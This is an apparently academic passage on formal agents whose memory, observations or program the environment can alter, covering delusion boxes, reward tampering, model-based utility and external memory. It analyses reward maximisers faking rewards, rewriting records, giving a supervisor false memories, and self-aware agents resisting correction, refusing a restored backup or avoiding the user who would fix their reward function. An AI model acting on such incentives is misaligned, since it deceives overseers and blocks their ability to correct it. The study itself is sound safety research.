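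### The probability of a memory state

Orseau and Ring's modification-aware agent starts from this weaker evidence. It has a memory state $m$ and a prior over environments, and it must work out how likely each environment was to produce $m$. It doesn't know what it has done or how many steps have passed.

Uncertainty about the time is already a problem for conditionalisation. Meacham points out that a person can reasonably be certain that it is one time and later be certain that it is another, which conditionalisation forbids. In *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, Titelbaum (2008) calls beliefs about when, where or who one is "self-locating" and argues that the usual update rules fail for them because their truth changes with the context.

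Orseau and Ring first suggest giving a memory state the probability $2^{-K(m)}$, so that simple memories are more likely than complex ones. This provides a probability for $m$ but says nothing about which environment produced it. They therefore consider a passive agent, which takes no actions and only watches its memory change. For deterministic environments, they define

$$\rho^*(m) := \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,q_t = m} \gamma_t,$$

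where $q_t$ is the memory state that environment $q$ produces at step $t$, and $\Gamma$ is the sum of all the $\gamma_t$. Each environment contributes its prior weight multiplied by the discounted share of steps at which it produces $m$. To find the probability of one environment, the agent divides its contribution by the total.

The agent needs the discount $\gamma_t$ because the same memory state may occur infinitely many times, and weighting every step equally would make the total infinite. Orseau and Ring use the horizon function for this purpose. An environment that always produces $m$ gives $m$ a probability of 1, while one that goes through every possible memory state once and reaches $m$ at step $T$ gives $m$ a probability of only $\gamma_T/\Gamma$.

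The formula reproduces the Shangri La result. If both journeys take the same time and end in the same memory state, they contribute equally, and the traveller should assign each a probability of 1/2. If the sea journey ends in that state only with probability $f$, its contribution is multiplied by $f$, and the probability of the other journey is again $1/(1+f)$.

### An infinite regress

Adding actions makes the problem much harder. AIXI knows its past, so it can plan by working forward to the horizon.

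A modification-aware agent can't plan this way. To evaluate an action now, it has to predict what it will do next, when its memory will contain some new state $m'$. At that point it will know only $m'$, and will have to consider every earlier memory state and action that could have led there. How likely each of these was depends on how the agent chooses its actions, including the choice it is trying to make now. It therefore needs its present choice to predict the future one, and the future one to make the present choice. (The absent-minded driver is in a small version of this circle, since his belief about which exit he has reached depends on his own plan.)

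Orseau and Ring's definition of the optimal stochastic policy avoids the circularity because it ranks complete policies before the agent starts. But they find the definition uninformative, since it doesn't give a probability for the agent's current memory state.

Their way out is to stop asking what the agent would have done. Instead, they consider every sequence of actions it could have taken under any policy and give all sequences of the same length equal weight:

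$$\rho^*(m) := \sum_q w_q\, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_t \gamma_t\, \frac{N_q(t,m)}{|\mathcal{A}|^t}.$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions, and $N_q(t,m)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which environment $q$ leaves $m$ in memory. The fraction is the probability that an agent choosing actions uniformly at random would end up with $m$ after $t$ steps. The agent's own policy no longer appears, so no regress arises.

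### Three explanations for one memory

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with three environments and two possible actions, 0 and 1. The copycat environment records only the agent's actions, the static environment always returns the same memory, and the print-ones environment ignores the actions and adds another 1 to the memory at each step.

Suppose the agent finds a patternless string of 20 bits in its memory, and the discount is $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. In the copycat world, it must have taken exactly those 20 actions, which is one of $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible sequences. The discount for step 20 is another factor of $2^{-20}$, so a copycat environment with prior weight $w_c$ contributes $w_c \times 2^{-40}$.

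In the static world, every sequence of actions leads to this memory at every step, so the actions and the discount cost nothing. But the program has to contain the string, which gives it a prior weight of about $2^{-20}$. The static world therefore outweighs the copycat world by about

$$\frac{2^{-20}}{w_c\, 2^{-40}} = \frac{2^{20}}{w_c},$$

which is more than a million to one, since $w_c$ is less than 1. The agent should be almost certain that it lives in a world where nothing it does has any effect on its memory.

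This estimate leaves out constant and logarithmic terms. For example, the static program must encode where its string ends as well as the string itself, which takes roughly another $K(20)$ bits. For so short a memory, these terms could noticeably reduce the ratio of a million, although a small $w_c$ would raise it. For a memory of 1,000 patternless bits, the ratio is about $2^{1000}$, so these terms hardly matter.

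The discount causes most of this gap. Both worlds have a factor of $2^{-20}$ for the content of the string, one because its program is longer and the other because the agent would have had to take exactly those actions. Only the copycat world has a second factor of $2^{-20}$, which is the discount for reaching step 20.

Orseau and Ring therefore also consider the discount $2^{-K(t)}$, which they describe as the closest possible to treating all steps equally. Step 1,000,000 has a weight of $2^{-1000000}$ under $2^{-t}$ but far more under $2^{-K(t)}$, because "one million" is a short description. Even a patternless number of that size needs only about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark its length.

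The table compares the contributions under both discounts, omitting $\Gamma$ and constant factors in the static world's weight. The print-ones environment has weight $w_p$.

| Memory and discount | Copycat | Static | Print-ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 patternless bits, $2^{-t}$ | $w_c\,2^{-40}$ | $2^{-20-K(20)}$ | 0 |
| 20 patternless bits, $2^{-K(t)}$ | $w_c\,2^{-20-K(20)}$ | $2^{-20-K(20)}$ | 0 |
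| 20 ones, $2^{-t}$ | $w_c\,2^{-40}$ | $2^{-K(20)}$ | $w_p\,2^{-20}$ |
| 20 ones, $2^{-K(t)}$ | $w_c\,2^{-20-K(20)}$ | $2^{-K(20)}$ | $w_p\,2^{-K(20)}$ |

The new discount reduces the gap between static and copycat on the patternless string from about a million to a constant factor. It does the same for the gap between static and print-ones on a string of 20 ones. This is an improvement because a memory that grows by a 1 at every step is a simple explanation for a row of ones, and it shouldn't become implausible just because 20 steps have passed.

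Under the new discount, the row of ones still counts against the copycat world by a factor of about a million, because an agent acting at random would be very unlikely to take action 1 twenty times in a row.

### Treating the past self as random

The formula has a serious weakness because real agents don't usually act at random. Consider an honest environment that always returns 0 and records everything truthfully. The agent has settled on action 0 and taken it 100 times, so its memory contains 100 copies of the pair (0,0). The formula assigns this a probability of $2^{-100}$, as if the agent had picked 0 each time by chance. But a short program can describe a static environment that contains the same record, because the record is so repetitive. Even with the discount $2^{-K(t)}$, the formula favors the static environment by a factor of about $2^{100}$.

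The agent's consistent behavior would lead it to conclude that its memory is frozen, even though every entry is true. If it had tossed a coin for each action instead, the record would need a much longer description, and with the same discount the honest and static worlds would be about equally likely.

Believing in the static world does not by itself change what the agent does, because every action there leads to the same memory and reward. But a slightly longer program could show the same record until the agent takes action 1, then give it the maximum reward forever. This world would also be far more probable than the honest one. Another program could offer the same reward for action 0. The agent's choice could then depend on which program is shorter on its reference computer, and hardly at all on its record.

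Averaging over all actions also discards the check that exposes some forgeries. In the toy case, the reward maximiser's record (0,0) (1,0) (1,0) fails that check, but the formula still gives it a probability of 1/8 in the constant environment, before any discount, the same as a record that passes. An agent that used its actual policy would give the failing record a probability of 0.

The formula works better when the agent compares honest environments with each other. Every honest environment that fits a record of 100 pairs has the same discount and the same factor of $2^{-100}$ for the actions. These cancel and leave only the prior weights, so the agent ranks these environments just as AIXI would. The formula goes wrong only when the agent compares honest environments with tampering ones, which is the comparison the agent most needs to make.

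An obvious repair is to replace the uniform average with one weighted by the probabilities that the agent's policy gives to its actions. This causes no difficulty if the designer has already fixed the policy. The regress returns only if the agent tries to derive its policy from the same beliefs. It would then need to find a policy and beliefs that are consistent with each other.

### Choosing the discount

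Orseau and Ring's formula uses the discount both as the horizon function, which determines how much the agent cares about each step, and in the probability of a memory state, where it determines the probability the agent assigns to being at that step. There is no obvious reason to use the same discount for both, and if we do, two agents with equal evidence can disagree about the world merely because one is more patient.

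Suppose that in Shangri La the sea journey takes ten steps longer than the mountain journey, and that the traveller's memory never changes after he arrives. With the discount $2^{-t}$, each extra step halves the sea journey's contribution. The traveller, who has no watch, should then give the mountains a probability of 1024/1025, or about 0.999, even though the coin was fair and he would have had the same memory either way.

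Orseau and Ring mention that counting only the first occurrence of $m$ in each environment would remove the need for a discount, but they doubt that this would give the true probability of a memory state in general. The same choice between counting every occurrence and counting only the first arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking, and she must judge how probable heads is when she wakes.

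- If she counts every waking equally, the answer is 1/3.
- If she counts only the first waking in each case, the answer is 1/2.
- If she counts every waking but applies the discount $2^{-t}$, with the wakings at steps 1 and 2, the answer is 2/5.

Titelbaum argues that Sleeping Beauty's belief in heads should fall below 1/2 when she wakes, which conflicts with counting only first occurrences. But his argument doesn't determine how an agent should weight infinitely many possible steps. One drawback of the discount $2^{-K(t)}$ is that no program can compute it exactly. Another is that it makes round numbers more probable than their neighbours, so an agent that had lost track of time would think itself more likely to be at step 1,000,000 than at step 1,000,003.

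Orseau and Ring present their formula as perhaps the best hope for a problem that may be intractable, and they suspect that there is no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities. A similar doubt applies to the single rational prior in Hedden's theory. In Shangri La this hardly matters, because the guardians have told the traveller the odds. Nobody tells the modification-aware agent the odds, and changing its discount or its assumption about its past actions can move it from near-certainty that its memory is frozen to taking its record seriously.

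## Whether a reward maximiser would protect its memory

So far, the agent has been unable to influence how the environment rewrites its memory. But an agent might be able to, for example by guarding the disk that stores its memory or by changing what is on the disk. Whether it has any reason to do so depends on what its utility function measures. Some agents gain from false inputs, and the delusion box is the simplest way to see which ones.

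### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment and a box between that environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation, and the box applies a function $d$ to it and passes the result to the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action for the inner environment and a program that sets $d$. At the start, $d$ leaves every observation unchanged.

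A reward maximiser reads its reward, a number from 0 to 1, off its observation, so it can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it would expect in a world with a box if it left the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, because the agent gets $r$ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. Using the box is therefore better whenever

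$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

The threshold is 1/2 for an agent that already earns nothing per step, 2/3 for $r = 0.5$, and about 0.91 for $r = 0.9$.

The agent may start using the box earlier than this, because the derivation assumes the worst case for using the box and the best case for leaving it alone. If the agent expects a reward of 0.5 per step whether or not the box exists, it should use the box once $P$ exceeds 0.5. If it also loses no reward by sending a program to a box that doesn't exist, any $P$ above zero is enough.

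Ring and Orseau assume the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as their argument requires. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, likewise says that exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as required. But a reward maximiser can stop exploring, and one that stops before finding the box will never use it.

Ring and Orseau compare the reward maximiser with the prediction seeker, the knowledge seeker and a goal-seeking agent. The goal seeker gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations meet a fixed condition, and each step of delay halves this utility. If the shortest sequence of observations that meets the condition takes 3 steps and meeting it without the box takes 10, the goal seeker will use the box when $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1/128.

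| Agent | What it programs the box to show | Can it still see the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | A reward of 1, with everything else unchanged | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | The shortest sequence that meets its goal | No |
| Prediction-seeking | A sequence that is easy to predict | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Nothing, most of the time | Yes |

The knowledge seeker avoids using the box constantly because it gains only by ruling out environments. It can use observations it has programmed itself to rule out environments without a box, but not to learn which of the environments with a box it is in. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but do not prove them, and their argument about the knowledge seeker concerns an agent that already knows its environment.

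The reward maximiser need not be deluded, so the name "delusion box" doesn't really suit it. A cleaning robot could set its reward to 1, still receive an accurate picture of a dirty floor, and know that the reward is fake because it has a record of what it told the box. Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information. It may even need accurate beliefs, since something in the world could switch off the box. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker, by contrast, have to replace their observations, so they stop receiving accurate information about the world.

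### Past rewards are already spent

A reward maximiser that fakes its current reward might be expected to fake its memories of past rewards too. The arithmetic of its utility shows why it gains nothing by doing so. At step $t$, the total discounted reward over its lifetime splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{k<t} \gamma_k r_k \;+\; \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k.$$

The sum on the left, the reward already received, is the same for every option because changing the record doesn't change how much the agent received. It therefore doesn't affect which option the agent chooses. The record can affect the sum on the right, the future reward, only by affecting what the agent does next, unless the agent is rewarded for having a particular memory.

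Let $m$ be an accurate memory, and let $F(x \mid m)$ be the future reward that the agent expects, on the evidence in $m$, if it goes on to act as though its memory were $x$. The agent chooses the best actions it can on the evidence in $m$, so

$$F(m \mid m) \ge F(x \mid m) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The agent therefore cannot rate a false record above the true one. By acting on a false record $x$ instead of the true record $m$, it loses $F(m \mid m) - F(x \mid m)$, which is zero if both records lead to the same actions. The agent values its memory only as a guide to action, and this difference measures that value.

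For example, suppose an agent has two levers and acts for 12 steps. In the first 10 steps it pulls each lever five times. The left lever always pays 0 and the right lever always pays 1. Only at step 11, the agent can use its turn to change every 0 in its record to a 1. This pays nothing, and the record shows step 11 as idle. If the agent did this, it would believe at step 12 that both levers always pay 1. It breaks ties alphabetically, so it would pull the left lever and get 0.

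| | Reward still to come | Real lifetime total | Total shown in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the record and pull right twice | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Rewrite the record, then pull left | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The reward maximiser compares 2 with 0 and keeps its record. An agent whose utility is the recorded total compares 7 with 10 and rewrites its record, although this lowers the real total. The two agents would behave identically if nothing could alter the record, because the recorded total would always equal the real one.

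In Orseau and Ring's model, the agent reads its reward from the whole memory state, so its incentive to tamper depends on which entries the reward function uses. If the function uses only the last entry, forging that entry works like a delusion box, while forging older entries gains nothing. If the function adds up all the recorded rewards, the agent would rewrite its past.

The knowledge seeker's utility, $-\rho$, also depends on its whole history, which reverses its advantage over the reward maximiser. An unaltered history never rules out the true environment, so if that environment has a weight of 1/1000, the remaining weight $\rho$ can never fall below 1/1000. A forged record of 20 patternless bits, unrelated to the recorded actions, could bring $\rho$ down to about a millionth. A knowledge seeker that judged its future by the record it would then hold would prefer the forgery to anything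 it could learn without tampering. The argument that it would avoid the delusion box doesn't help, because that argument relies on the record still containing the program that produced the false observations.

Designers can run into the same problem when they use the history to prevent cheating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* considers reward functions that depend on the agent's full history of actions and observations. If some deterministic policy reliably performs the task, a reward function can give reward only while the agent's history matches that policy, and false observations then bring no extra reward. This works only if the history is genuine, because an agent that could write its own history could make it match the policy without doing the task.

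A reward maximiser can sometimes gain reward by falsifying someone else's memory. In one of Everitt and Hutter's hypothetical cases, an AI system gives its human supervisor false memories of the system doing something good that it has not yet been rewarded for. This is consistent with the argument about past rewards, because the system has yet to receive the reward.

### Agents that foresee changes to themselves

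An accurate memory helps a reward maximiser earn future rewards, so it has a reason to protect that memory. However, it can act on this reason only if it foresees that its memory might change. The standard value function assumes the memory stays intact. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out that such formulas cannot express damage to the agent, so they cannot evaluate actions that would prevent that damage.

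Everitt and Hutter distinguish two ways an agent can plan when its policy may change. Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's policy at step $t$, $u$ its utility and $\mathbf{E}$ an average over its beliefs about the world. $do(\cdot)$ means setting the agent's policy to the given value.

- A self-corruption aware agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises $\mathbf{E}[u \mid do(\pi_t = \pi)]$. It adopts $\pi$ now and takes into account that something may later replace it.
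- A self-corruption unaware agent maximises $\mathbf{E}[u \mid do(\pi_{t:\infty} = \pi)]$. It plans as if it will follow $\pi$ forever, even if it has evidence that it won't.

In their model, the policy responds to the true history, so the model can't directly represent a false record. But rewriting an agent's memory has the same effect on its behaviour as changing its policy. If the environment replaces each history $h$ with a false one, $T(h)$, an agent with policy $\pi$ takes the action $\pi(T(h))$. An agent with an intact memory and the policy $\pi \circ T$ would take the same action.

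The lever example shows how the distinction affects the agent's choice. This time, the agent can't rewrite its record, but there is a 20% chance that an accident will change all the zeros to ones just before step 11. If that happens, the agent pulls left at step 11, gets nothing, and switches to the right lever for the last step, so its total is 1 instead of 2. Protecting the memory reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

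| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Value to an aware agent | $0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 1 = 1.8$ | 1.9 |
| Value to an unaware agent | 2 | 1.9 |

The aware agent gives up some reward to protect its record. The unaware agent declines, even if it knows all about the accident, because it assumes that it will pull the right lever whatever happens to its record.

Even an aware reward maximiser protects its memory only while the memory helps it earn reward. Everitt and Hutter prove that any future in which every reward is 1 is optimal for such an agent, whatever corruption produced it. The agent would choose an action that permanently erased its memory and gave it a reward of 1 at every step, provided that it expected less reward otherwise. It also doesn't protect its reward function from being replaced, because it maximises the reward whichever function produces it.

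Awareness also has a drawback. Everitt and Hutter expect aware agents to resist hackers and modify themselves carefully, but also to resist being made unaware. Unaware agents let their designers correct them, but have no incentive to improve themselves. Everitt and Hutter later wrote a replacement for this 2018 report with two colleagues. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* keeps the distinction under different names. In one of its examples, a reward function mistakenly rewards an agent for collecting rocks instead of diamonds, and the agent can have this corrected by visiting its user. An agent that plans to maximise its current reward function and foresees that the function may change avoids the user and collects rocks, while one that ignores possible changes doesn't avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

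The reward-tampering paper also suggests that some common learning algorithms may already belong to one type or the other. Q-learning, which estimates an action's value by assuming that the best actions will follow, may ignore changes to the agent. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may take those changes into account.

Awareness becomes a disadvantage once an agent's memory has been falsified, because an aware agent that trusts its memory will protect whatever record it has, accurate or not. If an accident has falsified the lever agent's record and an engineer offers to restore a backup, the agent will think the backup is the false version. It expects to make worse choices with the backup than with its present record, so it has reason to refuse. It would accept only if it gave some probability to its present memory being wrong, as a modification-aware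 agent does.

### Utility based on a model of the world

Hibbard's solution to the delusion box is to stop calculating utility directly from observations. The agent uses its history to find the most probable model $q$ of its environment, then calculates utility from what the model implies about the state of the world. If $z$ stands for a possible sequence of the model's internal states, the utility of a history $h$ is

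$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

For instance, a designer might want the agent to keep John Smith healthy. The agent's utility then depends on how likely he is to be healthy, given everything the agent has done and seen. This estimate has to include the agent's actions because some of them interfere with its observations. If the agent has just covered its camera with a photograph of John Smith looking well, its model can take this into account.

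One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a variable in the environment that is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then gets a new value at random, which may be the same as the old one. The agent's utility is 1 whenever its previous action matches the variable's current value, and it can use a delusion box to set what it observes. After a training period, an agent that watches the variable will be right on three of every four steps, and right half the time on the remaining one. Its average utility is

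$$\frac{3 + \tfrac12}{4} = 0.875.$$

If the agent keeps using the box, it can't follow the variable and averages only 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. It also needs its memory, because its predictions depend on the variable's last value and how long ago the variable changed. If it lost that information, it would have to guess until it had watched for long enough to recover it.

Hibbard illustrates the approach with examples but does not prove that it works in general. He also notes that once the agent has an accurate model of a deterministic environment, it has no reason to keep observing, since it can calculate what will happen. The designer also has to describe the object of the utility function before the agent has learned its model, and the description might match nothing in the model or more than one thing. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*,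 accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent without one would fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself while trying to dry its hair.

The reward-tampering paper develops this idea as belief-based rewards. A belief state summarises the agent's history, including what the agent needs to predict future observations. One example is a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The reward function takes the belief state as input instead of the latest observation.

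In the paper's example, a robot must move diamonds to a goal area, but it sees only four nearby squares and can stick pictures of diamonds onto its camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view would give the most reward for covering the lens with pictures and then looking at the goal area. A belief-based reward function can avoid this. The robot starts with a clear view and can clear the lens again later, so a model trained to predict its observations will predict better if it keeps track of where the real diamonds are.

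The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly, which can go wrong if the agent's predictive model changes. In one model, the numbers (0.9, 0.1) might mean that state 1 has a probability of 90%. A second model might list the states in the opposite order, so that the same numbers mean 90% for state 2. If the second model replaces the first and the reward function stays the same, the agent will be rewarded for the opposite of what it was rewarded for before.

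An agent that foresees changes to its predictive model may have reason to preserve the model, or to make sure that any change to it comes with a matching change to the reward function. The paper finds that an agent has no reason to preserve its model or tamper with it if it plans as though the current model will persist. Both results assume that the reward function is fixed and that the model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions.

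Preserving the predictive model doesn't preserve the agent's memory, however, since a forger can leave the model alone and change the history.

### If the environment can write the beliefs

Whether a model-based agent would choose a false memory depends on which beliefs it uses to evaluate the future. Suppose John Smith is ill and will not recover without treatment. The agent can give him a treatment that works 60% of the time and check the result, or change its own memory to show that he has recovered.

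| Option | Probability that he recovers, judged now | Average probability the agent will give his recovery later |
|---|---|---|
| Treat him and check | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Falsify the memory | 0 | 1 |

An agent that evaluates the future by its present beliefs will treat the patient, while one that evaluates it by the beliefs it expects to have later will falsify its memory. The two methods differ only when something can alter the memory. When the memory is safe and the agent updates by Bayes' rule, they always agree, because the average of the agent's possible later beliefs equals its present belief. If it treats the patient, for example, it will end up certain of his recovery 60% of the time and certain of his continued illness 40% of the time, so its average later belief in his recovery is 0.6, the same as its present belief.

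In Hibbard's examples nothing can alter the agent's history, so his formula doesn't have to distinguish these methods. The agent has no reason to falsify its record if $h$ stands for what really happened, but if $h$ stands for whatever its memory will contain, it has the same incentive to falsify it as the agent that maximised its recorded reward. Hibbard's comments on his own motives favour the version based on present beliefs. He says that he doesn't become addicted to methamphetamine because his model of the world predicts that addiction would harm things he cares about now, such as his health and his relationships, even though he would stop valuing them.

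The reward-tampering paper also comes close to this version. In its analysis, an agent at step 1 evaluates step 3 by the belief state its present model would reach by then, even if the agent will be using a different model. But the environment can influence that belief state only through the agent's observations. If the environment could also write to the belief state directly, and the reward depended on what was stored there, the agent would have reason to let the environment fill it with beliefs that score well. The environment would then act as a delusion box that changes the results of the agent's reasoning instead of its inputs.

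Using present beliefs removes the agent's motive to deceive itself, but the environment can still deceive it. If an outsider writes John Smith's recovery into the agent's memory, the agent will sincerely conclude that he needs no treatment, and will protect that conclusion for the same reason it would have protected the truth. Model-based utility therefore has to be combined with physical protection for the memory, or with beliefs that allow for tampering. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recognises the need for protection and says that guarding the small secure memory that holds the agent's keys becomes useful for whatever else the agent is trying to achieve.

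If an agent's beliefs are stored in the environment, other agents may also be able to read them and respond to them. The reward-tampering paper mentions a similar danger, that an agent might change its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. An agent could likewise have a reason to hold a false belief if others would treat it better for holding it. Hibbard also proves that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, but the proof assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. Either part of that assumption may fail for an agent that is physically part of its environment.

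## Formal models that place memory inside the environment

A real agent's memory, its program and the computer that runs it are all part of its environment. Formal models differ in which of these they place inside the environment. Whatever a model leaves outside is safe from tampering by definition, so the choice of model determines which kinds of tampering one can study.

### Memory that an agent writes to the world

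Toro Icarte and colleagues place memory outside the agent on purpose. Their external memory consists of a finite set $M$ of memory states, a set $W$ of writing actions, a rule for the starting state, and a writing distribution

$$\Gamma(m' \mid m, w, o, a, r, o').$$

At each step the agent sees the current observation $o$ and memory state $m$, then chooses an ordinary action $a$ and a writing action $w$ together. The environment returns a reward $r$ and a new observation $o'$, and $\Gamma$ gives the probability of each next memory state $m'$.

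In their examples, $\Gamma$ does what the agent asks, but $\Gamma$ can be any distribution, so the model can also describe unreliable storage. Suppose the memory is one bit, the agent copies it forward at every step, and $\Gamma$ stores the wrong value 1% of the time. After 100 steps the bit is correct with probability $(1 + 0.98^{100})/2$, or about 0.57, little better than chance.

$\Gamma$ can't express every forgery, because it depends only on what the agent can see or do. The environment that cuts the agent's record at regular intervals has to count real steps, and $\Gamma$ can't depend on a hidden count. Modeling that environment requires the general POMDP, in which the next memory state may depend on anything in the hidden state.

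Free access to memory also lets an agent mislead itself. In the test problem with the downward force, the agent should wait until it has pressed the button before recording that the force is off. While it is still learning, it may write "off" too early. Its memory then looks the same as when the reward is easy to reach, so the agent overestimates how good its position is.

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a related error in Q-learning, using the task that pays 1 for three actions in the right order. Suppose each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, and the agent stores only its latest action. Starting correctly is worth 0.81. If the agent starts with the second action instead, it has already failed, but its memory is the same as it would be after two correct actions. Q-learning estimates an action's value from the value it has assigned to the next memory state, so it rates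 this false start at 0.9, more than the correct start. In their experiment, the learner kept switching between the best policy and one that earned nothing. The error resembles that of the agent that judged John Smith's treatment by the beliefs it would hold later, although here no one has forged anything and the agent is not aiming to deceive itself.

Their remedy is to restrict what the agent can write. The agent can choose whether to save the current observation in a small buffer, but it can't save an observation it never made. Agents with a six-slot buffer solved navigation tasks in which agents with an LSTM, a neural network with internal memory, did no better than chance. In two other tasks, three-slot buffers consistently led to good policies, while about half the LSTM runs ended in poor policies. The restriction protects the agent only from its own false entries, since a forger who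 controls $\Gamma$ isn't bound by it.

### Observations that reveal the past

An environment can also hold information about the past even if no one set it up as a memory. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an observation $o$ as an "artifact" of a different observation $o'$ if the agent can observe $o$ only after it has observed $o'$. In the paper's example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, so whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before.

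They prove that artifacts reduce how much of its history an agent has to store. Let $H$ be a history with $m > 1$ observations, at least one of them an artifact. Then there is a sequence $H'$ with only $m-1$ observations such that

$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H').$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, so the shorter record predicts the next observation just as well. The proof removes the earlier observation, $O_{t-k} = o'$, and splits the information into two parts:

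$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H').$$

The last term is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and already determines $O_{t-k}$. This assumes that the artifact also determines $k$, the number of steps since $o'$. The definition does not require this. For example, Alice can infer from a folded page that she once saw it unfolded, but not when.

Martin and colleagues had agents search for a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell had its own faint pattern of dots, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. They compared agents of different capacities, measured by their number of learnable weights, with and without a visible path on the floor. One path was the shortest route to the goal. Another was a gradually fading trail that the agent left as it moved. The table shows the average total reward of simple Q-learning agents over 30 runs.

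| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path | Agent's own trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent that could see the shortest path and had 16 weights per action earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment replaced up to 48 weights of internal memory per action. The effect was smaller for neural networks. The largest network tested, with three layers of 32 units, earned 4,474 with the path and 4,179 without it.

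Whether this counts as memory is debatable. A path that the experimenters drew works more like a signpost, because it records nothing the agent did. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped, probably in part because they made places easier to tell apart. The trail is the best test, because it records the agent's own movements, but its results are weaker. In the clearest result, agents with 256 weights and a trail beat agents with 400 weights and no trail. However, without a trail, agents with 400 weights did slightly worse than agents with 256. Among agents with 256 weights, the trail adds 757, only about 1.4 standard errors.

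### Catching a forged memory

An artifact can expose forgeries that an agent would miss if it only compared its recorded actions with its policy. If Alice finds the folded page but doesn't remember ever opening the book, her memory is incomplete, even if her recorded actions match her policy. The traveller in Shangri La could use the same reasoning if he remembered the mountains but found sand in his shoes that the guardians had failed to remove.

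This works only if the forger does not control the agent's current observation. In the 2012 memory model the forger does control it, because the newest observation is part of the memory state. The agent also has to know which observations are artifacts. That knowledge would have to be in its policy or its prior, because a forger could rewrite any experience the agent learned it from.

Artifacts are better evidence of missing memories than of invented ones. The folded page proves that Alice saw it unfolded, even if she has forgotten it. But if she remembers reading the book and finds no fold, her memory may still be true, since the definition does not require every reading to leave a fold. She can detect an invented memory only if the real event would certainly have left a mark and that mark is missing. The artifacts in the paper also record only observations, not actions. Martin and colleagues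 point out that recording actions in a grid would require marks that show direction, and the paths they use look the same in both directions.

Few real marks are completely reliable. Let $f$ be the probability, before Alice sees the fold, that she opened the book and lost the memory, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that someone else would have folded the page if she hadn't opened it. If she always folds the page when she stops reading, then after she sees the fold the probability that she has lost a memory is

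$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)\,\varepsilon}.$$

With $f = 1/1000$, this is about 9% when $\varepsilon = 1/100$ and 99% when $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$. A mark is therefore useful against a forger only if other causes of the mark are rarer than forgery.

### Memory that the environment can't reach

Alexander, in *Private memory confers no advantage*, studies an agent with notes that the environment can neither read nor change, in addition to a full record of its actions and observations. He proves that some agent without private notes produces every history with exactly the same probability, in every environment. After a history $h$, this second agent takes action $a$ with probability

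$$\pi'(a \mid h) = \frac{P^\pi(ha)}{P^\pi(h)},$$

where $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability that the original agent would take the actions in $h$, given the observations in $h$. If $P^\pi(h)$ is zero, the choice doesn't matter, because the history never occurs.

For example, suppose the original agent tosses a fair coin at the start and writes down the result. After heads it takes action 1 with probability 0.9 at every step, and after tails with probability 0.1. The agent without notes takes action 1 half the time at first. If its first action was 1, it takes action 1 again with probability

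$$\frac{\tfrac12(0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(0.1)^2}{\tfrac12} = 0.82.$$

In effect, the agent uses its own past actions to infer what the notes probably contained. This can take far more computation, because the number of possible sets of notes grows exponentially with the length of the history.

The proof works only if the history of actions and observations is intact. If the environment rewrites that history, even one private bit can make a large difference. In the environment that rewards the agent only for actions that differ from its second action, a deterministic agent without private memory gets no reward. With one private bit, it can take action 0 the first time it finds $o_0$ in its memory, set the bit, and take action 1 from then on. It then gets a reward of 1 at every step from the third onward.

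In terms of behaviour, Hibbard's proposed small secure memory is useful only because the rest of the memory is vulnerable. Alexander excludes environments that can simulate the agent. He doesn't claim that real brains have private memory, and he points out that the human hippocampus is part of the environment, where the outside world can observe or modify it.

### When the environment can rewrite the program

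Besides adding a delusion box to the standard model, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. At each step the agent outputs a setting for the box, an ordinary action and a proposed new program. The environment returns an observation and the program $c_t$ that will actually run next, on an infinitely fast computer outside the environment.

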